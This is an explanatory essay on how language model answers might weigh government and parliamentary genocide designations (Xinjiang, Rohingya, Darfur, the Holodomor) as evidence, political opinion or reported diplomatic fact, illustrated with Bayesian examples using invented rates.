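# Government and parliamentary genocide designations as evidence in language model answers

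## What a genocide designation is and three ways an answer can use one

A genocide designation is an official declaration by a government or parliament that an event is a genocide. It is called a determination when the executive makes it, as US Secretaries of State have done for Xinjiang, the Rohingya and Sudan, and a recognition when a parliament makes it through a resolution, motion or law. A language model answering a question about such an event can treat the designation as a reason to believe that genocide occurred, discount it as a political opinion, or report it as a fact about the state's position. The resulting answers can differ considerably because governments, parliaments, investigators and courts all use the word "genocide", but they work from different material and their conclusions have different legal force.

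### The definition, and why intent is the hard part

The legal meaning comes from Article II of the Genocide Convention, a treaty of 1948. As the United Nations' fact sheet *The Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2023) sets it out, genocide has a physical element and a mental one. The physical element is any of five acts:

- killing members of the group
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm
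- deliberately subjecting the group to living conditions designed to destroy it physically, wholly or partly
- imposing measures meant to stop the group from having children
- moving its children by force to another group

The mental element, genocidal intent, is the intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, as such. The definition does not cover political groups or the destruction of a culture alone. It also sets no death-toll threshold, so a state could commit genocide by preventing births, and could kill a very large number of people without committing genocide.

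Investigators can establish killings from bodies, witnesses and satellite images, but the purpose behind them is harder to establish. As Prospect's *Genocide, in all the circumstances* points out, a government that intends genocide is unlikely to announce it, and will tend to hide it behind euphemism. The physical evidence is often ambiguous too. A burned village could result from a plan to destroy a group, a plan to drive it across a border, or a brutal campaign against insurgents, and only the first meets the definition.

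The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, requires "fully conclusive" evidence of genocidal intent. When the court infers intent from conduct, genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference. Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) recounts that in *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), the judges found serious crimes, including killings, on both sides but no genocidal intent, and dismissed both states' claims.

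The International Court of Justice first held a state responsible for committing genocide on 19 November 2026, in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026). The case concerned the military's "clearance operations" against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in western Myanmar. The judgment has 62 paragraphs on whether the acts took place and 96 on intent. Myanmar argued that its aims were counter-insurgency, displacement or collective punishment, but the majority held that none of these could reasonably account for the evidence as a whole. The vote was nine to six. *The Only Reasonable Inference* (Klamberg, 2026) reports that the judges agreed that genocidal intent need not be the only intent, but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed. Fifteen judges with the same record disagreed about the element that turns mass killing into genocide, which is worth remembering when a foreign ministry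 or a parliament states a conclusion in one line.

The wording of the definition can be read in different ways. US law takes "in part" to mean a part so large that its loss would destroy the group as a viable entity within its country, according to former State Department legal adviser John Bellinger in *What the ‘Genocide’ Label Means for U.S. Foreign Policy*. The ICJ also requires a "substantial" part, and it held that the roughly 815,000 Rohingya of northern Rakhine State met that test on numbers alone. The UN fact sheet refers to an intent to destroy a group physically. According to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), the court's 2026 judgment interprets destruction somewhat more broadly, as not limited to the death or physical injury of individual members, though destroying cultural heritage alone is still not enough.

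### Who makes the statement, on what material, and with what effect

In the United States, the Secretary of State makes an executive determination, generally on evidence that the State Department's policy and intelligence staff collect and its lawyers assess. The legal consequences are small. Bellinger notes that the US government has long read the Convention as obliging it to prevent and punish genocide only on US territory. Officials want a determination mostly for its other effects. Fox (2022) reported for the Associated Press, in *U.S. official says violent Myanmar repression of Muslim Rohingya amounts to genocide*, that Secretary of State Antony Blinken issued the Rohingya determination to build international pressure and lay the groundwork for legal action.

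A government may announce sanctions on the same day as a genocide designation, but they have their own legal basis. Blinken's statement on Sudan, *Genocide Determination in Sudan and Imposing Accountability Measures*, announced sanctions against the leader of the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary force fighting Sudan's army. The Treasury imposed them under an existing executive order on people who destabilise Sudan, and a separate entry ban was based on his involvement in mass rape, so neither measure depended on the genocide designation.

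An official can also use the word "genocide" without making a determination. During the Cold War, US officials spoke of genocide in Cambodia, Nicaragua and the Soviet Union. In *By Any Other Name*, a history of US practice for the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Buchwald and Keith found no clear sign that those remarks were based on the kind of analysis the State Department later developed. A model that describes all such remarks as US determinations overstates the record.

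A parliament recognises a genocide by voting. Its members can read reports or hear from survivors and historians first, but they don't have to follow rules of evidence or meet a standard of proof. The effects are mainly domestic. Ukraine's 2006 law on the Holodomor, the famine that killed millions of people in Soviet Ukraine in 1932–33, makes public denial unlawful in Ukraine but doesn't bind other countries. A parliament's recognition may also differ from its government's position, so attributing it to the country as a whole can be misleading. In April 2016 the British House of Commons voted unanimously that Islamic State's treatment of Yazidis and Christians was genocide, but the minister responding for the government said that he personally agreed and that the decision belonged to the courts.

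*When to Refer to a Situation as “Genocide”*, a note from the UN Office on Genocide Prevention, advises UN staff that governments and legislatures make these designations through processes that include political as well as legal assessments, and that the designations have no authority beyond the states concerned. According to the note, only a competent court can make the legal determination.

It also denies that power to the UN's own political organs and investigators. A UN inquiry, such as the fact-finding mission on Myanmar, is a panel that an intergovernmental body appoints to gather testimony, images and documents. It can conclude that genocide may have taken place, and UN officials can press for action on that basis, but the conclusion isn't legally binding on anyone. The mission on Myanmar worked to a standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", well below what the ICJ requires. In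 EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), the international lawyer Marko Milanovic writes that the judges called for some caution because of the lower standard but rated the mission's methods as rigorous. In a finding that bears directly on designations, the court held that the mission's factual reports were generally reliable but gave no probative value to the legal conclusions of third parties, Aceris Law reports.

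A judicial finding is a court's conclusion, after hearing evidence, that genocide did or did not occur. The ICJ decides whether a state is responsible, while national courts and international criminal tribunals try individuals. The parties can contest the evidence in open court. At the January 2026 hearings in the Myanmar case, The Gambia called three witnesses and an expert, and Myanmar called one witness, according to the UN's evidence-gathering body for Myanmar (IIMM's *ICJ*). The ICJ's judgment in that case is final, binds both states and orders Myanmar to make reparation to the Rohingya. It does not establish the guilt of any individual commander (the Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling*, 2026).

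Courts have made few findings of genocide, and when there is no judgment, it is often because no court could hear the case. The Gambia could sue Myanmar because both had accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction under the Convention. China joined the Convention with a reservation against the clause that grants this jurisdiction, so no state can use that clause to bring a case over Xinjiang. It is therefore true that no international court has found genocide in Xinjiang, but this is almost no evidence of what a court would find.

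### The main designations

| Date | Body | Type | Exact object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2006 | Parliament of Ukraine | Recognition (law) | The Holodomor of 1932–33, as genocide of the Ukrainian people |
| 19 January 2021 | US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo | Determination | Genocide by China, under the direction and control of its Communist Party, against Uyghurs and other ethnic and religious minorities in Xinjiang |
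| 21 March 2022 | US Secretary of State Antony Blinken | Determination | Genocide by members of Myanmar's military against the Rohingya |
| 30 November 2022 | German Bundestag | Recognition (motion) | The Holodomor, as genocide in a "historical-political" classification from today's perspective |
| 15 December 2022 | European Parliament | Recognition (resolution) | The Holodomor, as genocide against the Ukrainian people |
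| 7 January 2025 | US Secretary of State Antony Blinken | Determination | Genocide in Sudan by members of the RSF and allied militias |

A loose summary can misstate the details in the last column. Blinken accused members of the RSF and allied militias, and said in the same statement that Washington supported neither side in the war, so "The US says Sudan is committing genocide" would name the wrong party. His Rohingya determination likewise named members of the military, whereas the ICJ later held Myanmar responsible as a state. The Bundestag's motion, passed ninety years after the famine, is worded as a historical classification and does not read like a finding of legal liability. Historians still dispute whether the famine meets the Convention's definition.

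Pompeo's determination is the broadest of the American ones because it accuses a state and its ruling party. In January 2021 he described the genocide as ongoing, but a person who asks about Xinjiang today is asking about the present.

### One question, three answers

Suppose a user asks: "Is China committing genocide in Xinjiang?" A model that treats the 2021 determination as evidence might reply:

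"Probably yes, because the US Secretary of State determined in January 2021 that it was genocide, and a government with its own intelligence agencies and lawyers is unlikely to have said so without good grounds."

This answer takes a position on the event itself. It also assumes that the State Department is more likely to issue a determination when genocide is happening than when it is not. The likelihood ratio measures that difference by dividing the probability of the evidence if a claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. In an invented example, a model that would otherwise put the probability of genocide at 40 percent has prior odds of 2 to 3. A determination with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises those odds to 2 to 1, or about 67 percent. With a ratio of 1, the probability stays at 40 percent. The model also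 has to avoid counting the same facts twice. If it has already taken into account the public reports on camps and birth rates, the determination can add only what officials knew or judged beyond those reports. Finally, the model needs a reason to treat a conclusion from January 2021 as still correct.

The same determination, treated as political opinion, gives a different reply:

"That is disputed. The US determination of January 2021 does little to settle the question because it was a political judgment. An administration in open conflict with Beijing made it on its last full day in office."

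An answer that dismisses the determination as political makes an empirical claim about Washington, that political motives would have produced the determination more or less regardless of the facts (a likelihood ratio close to 1). That claim could be false, so the answer is less cautious than it may look, even though it makes no claim about Xinjiang. A government that dislikes a rival can still be right about it. The timing fits an internal review that ended with the term as well as it fits an outgoing official with a political point to make. A model that answers this way should also be ready to discount other governments' designations when the motives look similar, including designations aimed at states its users dislike.

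Used as a diplomatic fact, the determination yields this:

The United States declared on 19 January 2021 that China had committed genocide against Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang, a charge China's government denies.

Here the model uses attribution, wording that reports who made a claim and when without asserting the claim itself. The answer is accurate as long as the statement exists, its date and object are correct, and China denies the charge, all of which anyone can check. But the user asked whether genocide is happening and learned only what two governments say about it. If the answer stops there, the user will probably draw a conclusion anyway, and the model's choice of which governments to quote will have shaped it.

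The choice of verb can also make an attributed sentence suggest agreement. The sentence above uses "declared", where the State Department would say "determined". "Determined" suggests that the department found something out, and saying that a parliament "recognised" a genocide suggests that the genocide took place. A model that copies these official verbs can therefore end up endorsing a claim when it should only be reporting it.

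A longer answer can combine these uses, for instance by attributing the determination and then saying how much weight it deserves. But the model can mislead readers if it switches between uses without saying so, for example by opening with "the US determined" and writing "the genocide" two paragraphs later, as though attributing the claim had established it.

### How a designation gets into an answer

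A designation can reach a model's answer by two main routes, the first of which is training text. Developers build a language model by having it predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, adjusting its internal settings slightly with each example. Press releases, news stories, encyclopedia entries and speeches about the Xinjiang determination may all be in that collection. Some attribute the charge carefully, and others just use the phrase "the Uyghur genocide". The model retains something closer to a tendency to continue sentences in certain ways than a file of documents with their sources attached, so a claim that began as one official's declaration can reappear as plain fact. Further training, in which developers reward some styles of answer over others, then affects how readily the model gives a firm answer on contested subjects.

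The other route is retrieval. Many chatbots can search the web and give the model the pages they find to use in writing its answer. These pages usually include the name of the issuing body and the date, which makes accurate attribution easier. But the answer then depends on what the search returned, and a State Department statement, a Chinese foreign ministry rebuttal and a UN report would each influence it differently.

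The two routes also differ in how current their information is. Without search, a model whose training text ends before 19 November 2026 will describe the Rohingya case as pending and may offer Blinken's 2022 determination as the strongest official statement available. If the same model can search, it can find that a court has since ruled. No known study isolates how much a designation changes a model's answer by either route, so the discussion of that effect below is partly inferred from experiments on other kinds of sources and claims.

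## The case for treating a designation as evidence

The case for treating a genocide designation as evidence resembles the case for admitting expert testimony, which courts allow because the expert has examined something the judge can't assess alone. A government may hold satellite images, intercepted messages and interviews with survivors, and it employs lawyers who know the Genocide Convention's definition. A language model has only text. If a government with these resources examines an event and concludes that it was genocide, its conclusion is informative about the event as well as about the government, and a model that ignores it loses that information.

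This argument is about how a model should reason, so it doesn't depend on how models currently behave. It applies better to executive determinations than to parliamentary recognitions, because most members of a parliament have no access to intelligence and vote on material the public can also read.

Beth Van Schaack, a former deputy to the US Ambassador-at-Large for Global Criminal Justice, argued in 2021 that past US determinations were all warranted. Her experience inside the process makes her well informed but not disinterested. Suppose she is right about the five that Buchwald and Keith identified between the end of the Cold War and 2019: Bosnia, Rwanda, Iraq, Darfur and the areas held by Islamic State (ISIS). Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance that the next case will also be a success, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record,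 so five out of five becomes six out of seven, or about 86 percent. That is a good record, but five cases are too few to show that the next determination is nearly certain to be right. A determination can also be warranted by the evidence at the time and still be mistaken, and a UN commission disagreed with the one on Darfur within months.

### How the State Department reaches a determination

Much of what outsiders know about the process comes from Buchwald and Keith, both former State Department officials. For their 2019 study, they read the public record and declassified documents and consulted more than 60 people who had been involved, mainly current and former US officials. Their advisory group included Blinken, before he became Secretary of State. The study is therefore largely an insiders' account, though often a critical one.

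The authors call the process "de facto" because nobody has written it down and officials don't apply it uniformly. It usually goes like this:

1. **Someone raises the question.** The department doesn't automatically compare every mass atrocity with the Convention. Advocacy groups, newspaper columnists, members of Congress or officials have to press for it. The bureaus sometimes check that senior officials are open to a determination before they start collecting evidence.
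2. **Policy bureaus gather the facts.** Buchwald (2021), in *Ending Genocide*, names the bureau for the region and the Office of Global Criminal Justice, joined by the religious freedom office when the victims are a religious group. In some cases the department also commissions interviews with refugees.
3. **The Bureau of Intelligence and Research analyses the violence.** This is the department's own intelligence office.
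4. **The Office of the Legal Adviser compares the facts with the definition.** Its lawyers have historically read the Convention strictly, according to Bellinger.
5. **The Secretary of State decides.** The bureaus send up a memorandum or a set of papers, and the Secretary decides whether to say that genocide has occurred and in what words.

The work behind a State Department genocide determination generally takes months. Buchwald and Keith estimate about five months for Darfur and as many as sixteen for ISIS. By contrast, officials agreed within days to describe the violence in Darfur and Kosovo as ethnic cleansing. When Secretary of State Lawrence Eagleburger accused Serbian leaders of crimes against humanity in December 1992, he seems to have done so without a long memorandum. The department has evidently treated genocide as a harder conclusion to reach, which is part of why its genocide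 determinations might deserve some weight.

The process has no fixed standard of proof, however, so a model can't tell from a determination whether the Secretary was 60 percent or 95 percent sure. Buchwald and Keith argue that a government need not wait for the conclusive evidence that the ICJ demands, because it is supposed to help prevent genocide. They add that other countries would discount US statements if the standard fell noticeably below the courts'.

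The study also predates the determinations on Xinjiang, the Rohingya and Sudan. In May 2021, four months after the Xinjiang determination, Buchwald described the same general process but did not say how officials had reached that decision. The claim that any of these three determinations went through every step is an inference.

### The Rwanda memorandum of May 1994

When Buchwald and Keith wrote, only one memorandum asking a Secretary of State to approve using the word "genocide" appeared to have become public. Three assistant secretaries and the Legal Adviser sent that memorandum, titled "Has Genocide Occurred in Rwanda?", to Secretary Warren Christopher in May 1994, about six weeks after Hutu extremists in Rwanda began killing the Tutsi minority. *The US and the Genocide in Rwanda 1994* (Ferroggiaro, 2001) describes the memorandum and the intelligence and legal analyses behind it.

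The intelligence analysts reported between 200,000 and 500,000 dead. They found "substantial, circumstantial evidence" implicating senior government and military officials in the systematic killing of Tutsi and moderate Hutu. They also concluded that the Rwandan Patriotic Front, the Tutsi-led rebel army, did not appear to have committed genocidal atrocities. That comparison matters because a government accused of genocide can often reply that it is fighting a civil war in which both sides kill civilians.

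Joan Donoghue, an assistant legal adviser who later became president of the ICJ, drafted the legal analysis. She found that most of the dead were Tutsi civilians and that the killers had apparently acted with the required intent. She considered an accurate death toll "not critical" and saw "little question" that genocidal acts had occurred. But Buchwald and Keith note that the department never considered whether Hutu and Tutsi were distinct ethnic groups under the Convention, a point that the UN tribunal for Rwanda had to settle before convicting people of genocide.

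Christopher's public position was weaker than this advice. He authorised officials to say that "acts of genocide" had occurred, while letting US delegations support international resolutions that used the word "genocide". According to a later guidance document for the department's Africa bureau, there was no legal difference between the two phrases. Christopher finally accepted the word "genocide" on 10 June, after a front-page report in the *New York Times* on the government's efforts to avoid it.

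Officials hesitated mainly because they feared what would follow. A Pentagon discussion paper of 1 May, which Ferroggiaro quotes, warned that a genocide finding could commit the government to "do something". Kreczko (1994), a legal adviser at the White House, told a colleague in an email of 26 May that such a finding would create no legal duty to act but would increase political pressure, as GBH's *Clinton Aides Weighed Fallout of Calling Rwanda Killing Genocide* (2014) reports.

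This reluctance supports treating a designation as evidence, because people give more credit to a statement when the speaker had a reason not to make it. If officials expect a determination to bring demands for troops, money or sanctions, they are unlikely to issue one on weak evidence. *Ending Genocide* (2021), a hearing summary by the US religious freedom commission (USCIRF), reports Van Schaack's advice at the 2021 hearing that policy towards the responsible state could not continue unchanged after a determination. Following that advice would give officials another reason to hesitate. The argument is weaker when officials want to make a determination, as they did ten years after the Rwandan genocide.

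### The Darfur survey of 2004

In 2003 Sudan's government and allied Janjaweed militias began attacking non-Arab communities in Darfur, in the west of the country. Secretary of State Colin Powell indicated that he would call the attacks genocide if a proper inquiry supported that conclusion. In a June 2004 memorandum, *Genocide and Darfur*, the State Department's legal adviser, Taft, wrote that the difficult question was whether the attackers specifically intended to destroy certain non-Arab ethnic groups. He noted that in Bosnia the Secretary had inferred intent from the nature and scale of the atrocities.

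The department then sent investigators to eastern Chad, where about 200,000 people from Darfur had taken refuge. The investigators interviewed 1,136 of them in July and August. According to the State Department's *Documenting Atrocities in Darfur*, the interviewers picked a sector of a camp at random, visited every tenth dwelling from a fixed point, and chose one adult at random in each. They conducted the interviews in private, with only a translator present.

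Sixty-one percent of the refugees had seen a family member killed. Four-fifths had seen their village completely destroyed, and two-thirds reported bombing from the air. About half said government soldiers and militiamen had attacked together, and another quarter said soldiers had attacked alone. These answers undercut the government's claim that it had been unable to stop the militias.

Other questions addressed motive. About a third of the refugees had heard racial insults during an attack. The team asked 400 of them about rebels, and nearly nine in ten said there had been no rebel activity in or near their village before the attack. If that is accurate, most of those attacks are hard to explain as fighting against insurgents.

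This was serious research, but it sampled refugees in Chad, not the population of Darfur. The team did not conduct interviews in western Sudan, where another 1.2 million displaced people remained. The Fur, the region's largest non-Arab group, made up only 8 percent of the sample, while the Zaghawa made up 46 percent. A model can safely say that 61 percent of refugees in Chad saw a relative killed, but it should not present that figure as the share of all Darfuris.

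### How far a designation should move the estimate

The likelihood ratio, introduced earlier, shows how much a designation should count. To take an example with invented rates, suppose a mass atrocity is known to have taken place, and a model assigns equal probability to genocide and to some other crime, such as ethnic cleansing. A government issues a designation in 30 percent of genocides and in 5 percent of other mass atrocities, so the likelihood ratio is 30 divided by 5, or 6. A designation from that government therefore moves the odds of genocide from even to 6 to 1, which raises its probability from 50 to 86 percent.

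Now suppose that the designating government is a rival of the accused and uses the word more freely, applying it to 50 percent of genocides and 20 percent of other mass atrocities. The rival recognises more real genocides but also makes four times as many false accusations, so its designation is only 2.5 times as likely in a genocide as in another mass atrocity.

| Designating government (invented rates) | Designates if genocide | Designates if another mass atrocity | Likelihood ratio | Probability of genocide after a designation | Probability of genocide after silence |
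|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rivalry with the accused | 30% | 5% | 6 | 86% | 42% |
| Rival of the accused | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 71% | 38% |

A rival's designation is weaker evidence in this example, but its ratio is still well above 1, the value that would justify dismissing it. US history gives some support to both halves of the example. In 1988 the State Department rejected the idea that Iraq's killings of Kurds might be genocide. It accepted the idea in 1995, after Iraq had become an enemy by invading Kuwait. Buchwald and Keith conclude that the hostility clearly made the finding easier, but that officials still approached it with considerable rigour. The officials wanted other countries to bring a case to the ICJ, so they had reason to expect judges to test the claim.

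Kosovo is a better example of restraint. In 1999 the United States was bombing Serbia and had an obvious interest in accusing it of genocide. Officials mostly spoke of "indicators of genocide". A few senior figures went further, but the government never concluded that genocide had taken place.

The starting probability matters as much as the ratio. Buchwald and Keith expect relatively few mass atrocities to fit the Convention's definition, so even odds may be too high a starting point. If the starting probability is 20 percent, the same ratio of 6 raises it to only 60 percent. An answer of "probably genocide" based on a designation therefore also depends on the starting probability, and a good answer would include the evidence for that probability too.

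### Why silence counts for less

In the first row of the table, the government stays silent in 70 percent of genocides and 95 percent of other mass atrocities. Because these rates are close, silence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.74 and lowers the probability of genocide only from 50 to 42 percent. A designation from a government that rarely issues them can still give a model fairly strong evidence of genocide, even though that government's silence provides very little evidence against it.

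The historical record suggests that governments often stay silent for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Buchwald and Keith found that US leaders hesitate when a determination would damage a useful relationship, limit their options or create pressure to act. In the cases of South Sudan and the Central African Republic, staff discussed a legal analysis but apparently never pursued it seriously. Some doubted they could collect enough evidence, while others thought the effort would be better spent elsewhere.

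A government's silence can also be temporary. In early 2018, 18 investigators supported by the State Department conducted more than 1,024 interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. A former lawyer for the group that ran the investigation told the 2021 hearing that the circumstantial evidence was enough to establish genocidal intent, yet USCIRF recorded that the government had still made no public determination. Blinken issued one the following March. The government's delay would have misled a model that treated the four years of silence as evidence against genocide.

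The public occasionally doesn't hear about a determination. The department kept its 1995 decision on Iraq largely private, and the decision was so little known that the department's own 2004 list of past determinations left it out. The British government's policy is to leave such determinations to the courts, so the lack of a British designation isn't evidence either way.

### When a second government agrees

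Two designations provide twice as much evidence as one if the governments investigated separately. If each had a likelihood ratio of 6, together they would turn even odds into 36 to 1, a probability of 97 percent. But the second government may have read the same UN report, the same newspaper investigations and the first government's announcement. The model then has to estimate how much more likely the second designation is in a genocide than in another atrocity, *given that the first government has already issued one*.

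Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the second government follows the first in 60 percent of genocides and 50 percent of other mass atrocities. Its designation then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, which raises the odds from 6:1 to 7.2:1 and the probability from 86 to 88 percent. A second designation deserves more weight than this if the government ran its own interviews, had its own intelligence, or often disagrees with the first.

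A model can also double-count designations from one country. Secretary of State John Kerry determined in 2016 that ISIS had committed genocide, and his successor Rex Tillerson made a similar statement in 2017. Unless Tillerson's staff had important new evidence, a model should treat the two statements as little more evidence than one. Repetition in the press adds even less. A model may have learned from thousands of articles about a single determination, but the number of articles reflects how newsworthy the determination was, not how likely it is to be correct.

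Powell's determination relied partly on the Darfur survey, so a model that has already counted the survey can't also give the determination full weight. The same problem arises with the public reports on Xinjiang.

### Stronger support for the facts than for the label

The example so far assumes that a mass atrocity took place. The accused government often denies even that, and a designation may be better evidence that an atrocity occurred than that it legally was genocide. Suppose a model gives a 40 percent chance to genocide, 40 percent to another mass atrocity and 20 percent to no mass atrocity. The designating government issues designations in 30 percent of genocides, 5 percent of other mass atrocities and 0.5 percent of cases with no mass atrocity. After a designation, the chance that no mass atrocity occurred falls from 20 percent to under 1 percent, while the chance that there was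 an atrocity but not genocide is still about 14 percent. These numbers are also invented, but the pattern should hold whenever a government is less likely to wrongly conclude that mass killings occurred than to misjudge their purpose.

The officials who worked on Darfur were divided in this way. The department's published survey describes widespread killing and destruction, and calls them "crimes against humanity" but not genocide. On whether they were genocide, Buchwald and Keith quote the legal adviser as saying, "We can justify it one way, or we can justify it the other." Pierre-Richard Prosper, the ambassador for war crimes issues, thought the evidence of genocide overwhelming, but recalled that the most compelling evidence of intent came from outside the survey. These two senior officials had access to the same department's material and disagreed about how clear the legal conclusion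 was, though neither disputed that the attacks had happened.

A model that uses Powell's determination as evidence should treat it as strong support for the claim that government forces and militias attacked civilians on a large scale, and as more modest support for the claim that they intended to destroy a group.

### The problem of unpublished reasoning

An expert witness has to explain an opinion and answer questions about it, whereas a Secretary of State can announce a conclusion and keep the reasons secret. Powell published the survey results but said little about intent except that the evidence supported it and that it could be inferred from deliberate conduct. Kerry explained even less about why his ISIS determination included Christians as well as Yazidis. The case concerning the Yazidis was relatively clear, but ISIS claimed to let Christians live if they paid a tax. Buchwald and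 Keith could only list possible reasons for including them. Kerry might have believed that some fighters wanted to kill all Christians, or he might have read "destroy" more broadly than the courts do. A reader who accepts the first reason might reject the second.

The best reply is that when a government publishes its fact-finding, a model can cite that work directly instead of relying on the secret part, and the user can check the sample, the questions and the results. The Darfur survey would be worth citing even if Powell had never called the violence genocide. This answers much of the objection, but it also gives the designation a smaller role. Beyond the published facts, the designation can add only the government's secret intelligence and its legal judgement, which no outsider can check. Buchwald and Keith themselves recommend that the department explain its conclusions publicly and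 declassify what it can.

If a user asks whether the attacks in Darfur in 2003 and 2004 were genocide, a model following this approach might begin with what the refugees reported in the 1,136 interviews. It could then say that Powell, who had access to intelligence the public has not seen, concluded in September 2004 that genocide had taken place, and that his conclusion is some reason to believe the attackers meant to destroy the groups they attacked. It would add that his legal adviser thought the evidence could support either answer.

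## The case for treating a designation as political opinion

Members of a parliament can vote to recognise a genocide without determining what the perpetrators intended. They may want to support an ally, honour constituents whose families survived the killing, or hold a coalition together. If they would have passed the same resolution on much weaker historical evidence, its passage has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a model should give it no weight when assessing whether genocide occurred.

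A designation can be a political opinion even if the parliament is sincere and correct. The argument is strongest for recognitions of events from long ago, because anyone can read the same books and archives as the legislators. It is weaker for executive determinations, although the timing of Pompeo's statement on Xinjiang raises the suspicion that it too was political. The Holodomor is a good test case because dozens of parliaments have voted on it and historians still disagree about whether it was genocide.

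### The votes on the Holodomor

*The Holodomor of 1932–1933 in Memory Politics during the Russo–Ukrainian War* (Latysh, 2024) lists 33 states, not counting Ukraine, that recognised the famine as genocide between 1993 and 2023.

| Period | States | Number |
|---|---|---|
| October 1993 to April 2004 | Estonia, Australia, Canada, Hungary, Vatican | 5 |
| November 2005 to March 2008 | Lithuania, Georgia, Poland, Peru, Paraguay, Ecuador, Colombia, Mexico, Latvia | 9 |
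| April 2008 to February 2017 | None | 0 |
| March 2017 to December 2018 | Portugal, United States | 2 |
| April 2022 to July 2023 | Czech Republic, Brazil, Moldova, Ireland, Germany, Chile, Bulgaria, Belgium, Iceland, France, Slovenia, United Kingdom, Luxembourg, Slovakia, Croatia, Netherlands, Italy | 17 |

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a state joined this list about once every 21 months. Afterwards, 17 joined in less than 16 months. The smaller cluster, from 2005 to 2008, came during the presidency of Viktor Yushchenko, who made the famine central to Ukraine's national memory. Latysh, a Ukrainian historian displaced by the war, writes that the invasion "significantly accelerated" recognition and that the subject has always been politicised.

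The list is approximate. It omits Romania, which is among the 2022 recognitions listed in *Parlamentarische Anerkennung von Genozidverbrechen* (2026), a briefing by the German Bundestag's research service. It also counts Brazil, Ireland and the United Kingdom, where only one chamber voted. In the Holodomor Museum's *Historian Liubomyr Lutsiuk* (2026), Lutsiuk says that neither the US nor the UK has recognised the genocide at state level. A model's answer that gives a total should therefore specify what is counted.

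Anniversaries explain only some of the timing. The ninetieth anniversary of the Holodomor fell in the winter of 2022–23, and recognitions of the Armenian genocide clustered around its centenary in 2015. But the Holodomor's eightieth anniversary brought no recognitions, and the Czech and Brazilian votes came in April 2022, within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On 16 November 2022 Ukraine's parliament appealed to the parliaments of the world to recognise the genocide. Moldova and Ireland recognised it eight days later, and Germany did so within two weeks of the appeal.

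A petition for Germany to recognise the Holodomor as genocide, begun in December 2018, gathered more than 73,000 signatures, according to Sergiychuk in *Paralysis of Historical Memory*, but the Bundestag did not act on it then. In 2022 the Christian Democrats, by then in opposition, revived the idea and drafted a resolution. Savinok (2023), in *Transcript of the interview with Knut Abraham*, asked Abraham, one of the members behind the resolution, why the attempt had succeeded this time. He answered that 2022 "was the political momentum". He said the earlier doubts about the definition of genocide and about historical details were "still there", but everyone could now see how Russia was treating Ukraine, and that had made the difference.

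Abraham's party wanted a plain sentence of recognition. The Social Democrats, who led the government, resisted, and four members from different parties settled on the more complicated wording about a "historical-political" classification. That phrase was partly a compromise to secure a joint motion, though a reader could easily take it for scholarly caution alone. According to Ukrinform's *Bundestag recognizes Holodomor as genocide of Ukrainian people*, members voted by a show of hands without a count. The Left and the Alternative for Germany abstained. Abraham said nobody had invited either party to the talks.

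Bundestag members openly linked the motion to the war. In the debate, the Green politician Robin Wagener called the parallels with the present "unmissable", the broadcaster DW reported. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Says Berlin Tried to Demonize Russia With Famine Ruling* (2022) describes the text as a "warning" to Russia. The adopted motion (in English, the Bundestag's *The Holodomor in Ukraine*) also calls on the government to keep supporting Ukraine with money and weapons. Some Germans objected at the time, including the daily Berliner Zeitung, which accused members of giving in to Ukrainian pressure and bending history to political needs, according to the Irish Times' *Germany recognises Stalin-era Ukraine famine as genocide* (2022).

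The vote doesn't appear to have rested on new historical evidence. The motion's argument is that Soviet officials confiscated grain from starving villages, sealed off the worst-hit regions and persecuted Ukraine's cultural elite. Historians had known all of this for decades, and the motion cites no study or document for it. Russia's conduct in 2022 was new, but it isn't evidence of what Stalin intended ninety years earlier.

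Parliaments can also get basic facts wrong. Australia's Senate in 2003 and its House of Representatives in 2008 said that an estimated 7 million Ukrainians had starved to death. That figure was common at the time, and the members evidently repeated it. Latysh reports that demographers from Ukraine and the United States later used archival records to estimate 3.94 million direct deaths. An error that large suggests that a recognition may be weak evidence even of an atrocity's scale, let alone its purpose.

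### What the historians disagree about

Historians on both sides accept that the famine was largely man-made, that it killed millions of people in Ukraine and that Stalin's government bore responsibility. They disagree about whether Stalin meant to destroy Ukrainians as a group, in whole or in part, or was willing to let peasants die for the sake of grain, industry and political control.

Robert Conquest, a British historian, made the first book-length case for genocide in *The Harvest of Sorrow* (1986), arguing that Stalin had planned the famine. James Mace, an American historian who had helped Conquest with the book, then directed research for a US government commission, which reached the same conclusion in 1988. Mace used survivors' accounts to argue that the authorities had prevented starving Ukrainians from leaving. Researchers later found a January 1933 directive in which Stalin restricted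 peasants' travel out of Ukraine and the Kuban, a mainly Ukrainian region in southern Russia. The directive is strong evidence that he knew people were fleeing hunger and chose to keep them there.

The Italian historian Andrea Graziosi places the decisive step later than Conquest did. He argues that collectivisation caused a famine, which Stalin then turned against Ukraine because he feared Ukrainian nationalism. Graziosi estimates that without that decision, the famine would have killed hundreds of thousands of people at most. As evidence, he can point to December 1932, when the Soviet leadership ordered a campaign against Ukrainian cultural and educational institutions while its officials were stripping the countryside of grain. The Convention's list of genocidal acts includes imposing living conditions meant to destroy a group, so a famine could qualify if it was imposed with that intent.

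The most important recent evidence is a 2021 statistical study by the economists Andrei Markevich, Natalya Naumenko and Nancy Qian, which compared death rates and grain policy across the Soviet Union. In normal years Ukraine had a lower death rate than the rest of the country, 18 per 1,000 people against 22. In 1933 the rate rose to 60 per 1,000 in Ukraine but only to 30 in Russia and Belarus. The government also took a larger share of the grain from areas with more Ukrainians. The study came out a year before the wave of recognitions, but Abraham did not mention it when he explained the German vote.

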